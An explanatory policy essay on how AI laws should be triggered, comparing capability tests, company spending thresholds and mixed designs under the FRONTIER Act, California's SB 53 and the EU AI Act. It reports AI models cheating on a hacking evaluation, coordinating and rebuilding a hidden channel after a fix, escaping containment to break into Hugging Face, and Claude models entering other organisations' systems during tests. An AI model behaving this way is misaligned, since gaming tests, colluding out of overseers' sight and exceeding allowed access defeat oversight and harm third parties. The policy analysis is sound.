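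Their main objection to capability triggers is that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties in its model, because it would come under the law only if it found one. They think this would do particular harm because the public depends on large developers for information about what advanced models can do. They also point out that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Regulation is partly meant to help settle those questions, so it would be odd to require an answer before the law applies.

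Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a skilled agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. Testing each model alone could miss this danger.

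Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. They can approve a drug as a product because what its maker does after it ships seldom makes it riskier. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models, tools and safeguards after release.

Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, for example, an old model with a better scaffold may not count as one. Under a company-based law, the developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in any of its systems.

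A company might try to avoid the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They have more trouble with the case of a small company whose model is dangerous. They concede that they have no very good answer if such models become common, though they recommend heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

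Company size also can't determine which safeguards a particular model needs. Suppose a covered company has ten models and only one could help a novice make a pathogen. Putting strict biological filters on all ten would burden users of the other nine for no benefit, and the company needs a test to find the one that requires them. If the law requires expensive safeguards after a dangerous finding, the company again has an incentive to avoid that finding. The incentive is weaker than before because the company can't lawfully avoid testing and reporting, though it could still test badly.

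### The Hugging Face incident

The third premise is that tests come early enough. But OpenAI's models were still being tested for hacking ability when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised by CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

OpenAI had a warning weeks earlier, when models in training coordinated to cheat on their tasks, according to a timeline cited by CSIS. OpenAI discovered the coordination after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the agents had recreated their communication channel, and they later used it during the attack.

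Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that, after the incident at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. A duty that begins at release, or only when that test produces a dangerous result, would have begun too late to prevent it. The evaluation was itself dangerous, so OpenAI needed precautions in place before it knew the result.

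In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new containment language in the FRONTIER Act because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A duty to contain models during testing could apply before there are any test results.

### How far EU duties reach before release

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers such an incident. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying points to the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, likewise concludes that internal research models and pre-release tests generally fall outside the act.

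A Commission official disagrees and thinks the act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act gives this view some support, because its exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A live company network arguably counts as real-world conditions, even if nobody meant to test the model there.

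Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. The official's interpretation would let the Commission investigate a model's escape. But if the act applies only after a model has escaped, it doesn't oblige the developer to prevent the escape.

The Commission had little formal power when the incident happened, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. Both companies had briefed it before going public, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 29 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use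 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission considered what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and demanded more detail. It had not found a breach.

Other EU rules apply earlier, including the duty to notify the Commission and, for companies that have signed the code of practice, its requirement to test models during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta had not by the end of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The dispute over the act's scope matters more for a company that hasn't signed, because it may determine whether any European duty applies to its internal tests.

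### Testing before internal use

Supporters of capability triggers can reply that legislators should require tests earlier. A law could make developers test a model at set points during training, and again before employees or internal AI agents start using it. American states have moved partly in this direction. California requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and Huxiu's commentary notes that Illinois's law covers development. But the commentary adds that the main disclosure duties in these laws still depend on deployment.

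Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model's capabilities are hardest to measure during training, when they may not be settled. This is a good reason not to base a burdensome duty on an early test, but it matters less if the duty is light and reversible. For example, if a partly trained model solves moderately difficult hacking tasks, the law could require stricter isolation before training continues. A false alarm would cause the developer some delay and inconvenience.

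Results from earlier models can also help. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident. A law could have required the company to use its strictest isolation when testing any later model of similar or greater general ability. Neither approach covers the first model to make a sudden jump, since its developer would have no warning from an earlier result. Some precautions therefore have to apply before any test.

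### Basic duties for all large developers

In a mixed design, basic duties apply to all large developers, and test results only add to them. The FRONTIER Act would work largely this way. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents.

A second tier would cover developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on development. They would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they follow it. Only the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A low test score would not exempt any developer from these duties, though test results could influence the verifier's judgement and help justify a suspension.

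King points out that the top tier covers only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before selling anything and still avoid the strictest review. He would apply it to companies that meet either condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger doesn't have this problem because it depends only on spending.

A broader version of the mixed design could divide duties like this:

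| Duty | Trigger | When it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator, secure the weights and isolate tests | Planned computation or yearly spending | Before training |
| Test at set points and report all results | Planned computation or yearly spending | From the start of training |
| Isolate the model more strictly and limit internal use | An early test or an earlier model's result | During training |
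| Add safeguards against a particular misuse | A capability result | Before internal use or release |
| Suspend the model | A capability result, plus evidence about access and safeguards | Whenever the evidence is strong enough |

This arrangement reduces the harm from a false negative. In the earlier example, the weaker test missed 8 of 20 dangerous models. If the basic duties prevented half the harm from each model, the harm from those 8 misses would be halved. The benefit would be smaller with the more sensitive test, which missed only 2. Basic duties are therefore most valuable where tests are poor, provided the duties prevent much of the harm. Secure weights and isolated tests, for example, would do little to stop a criminal who uses a released model through an ordinary account.

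The main burden falls on large developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Maldonado calls excessive coverage a "compliance tax" and proposes that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would spare some companies unnecessary paperwork but bring back the incentive to avoid a high score. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI should be able to afford reporting and isolated testing, but expensive safeguards are harder to justify without evidence about the particular model.

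If test results can only add duties, however, a developer gains nothing legally by investing in a better test. Heim and Koessler would avoid this problem by allowing precautionary safeguards based on computation, as long as the developer can later remove those that prove unnecessary. For example, a regulator could require strict biological filters by default above a certain amount of computation, and lift the requirement if a sufficiently sensitive test finds no dangerous biological capability. The duties to report, secure the weights and isolate tests would remain, so a mistaken negative result would not remove all protection.

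Congress may change the balance between these triggers. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.
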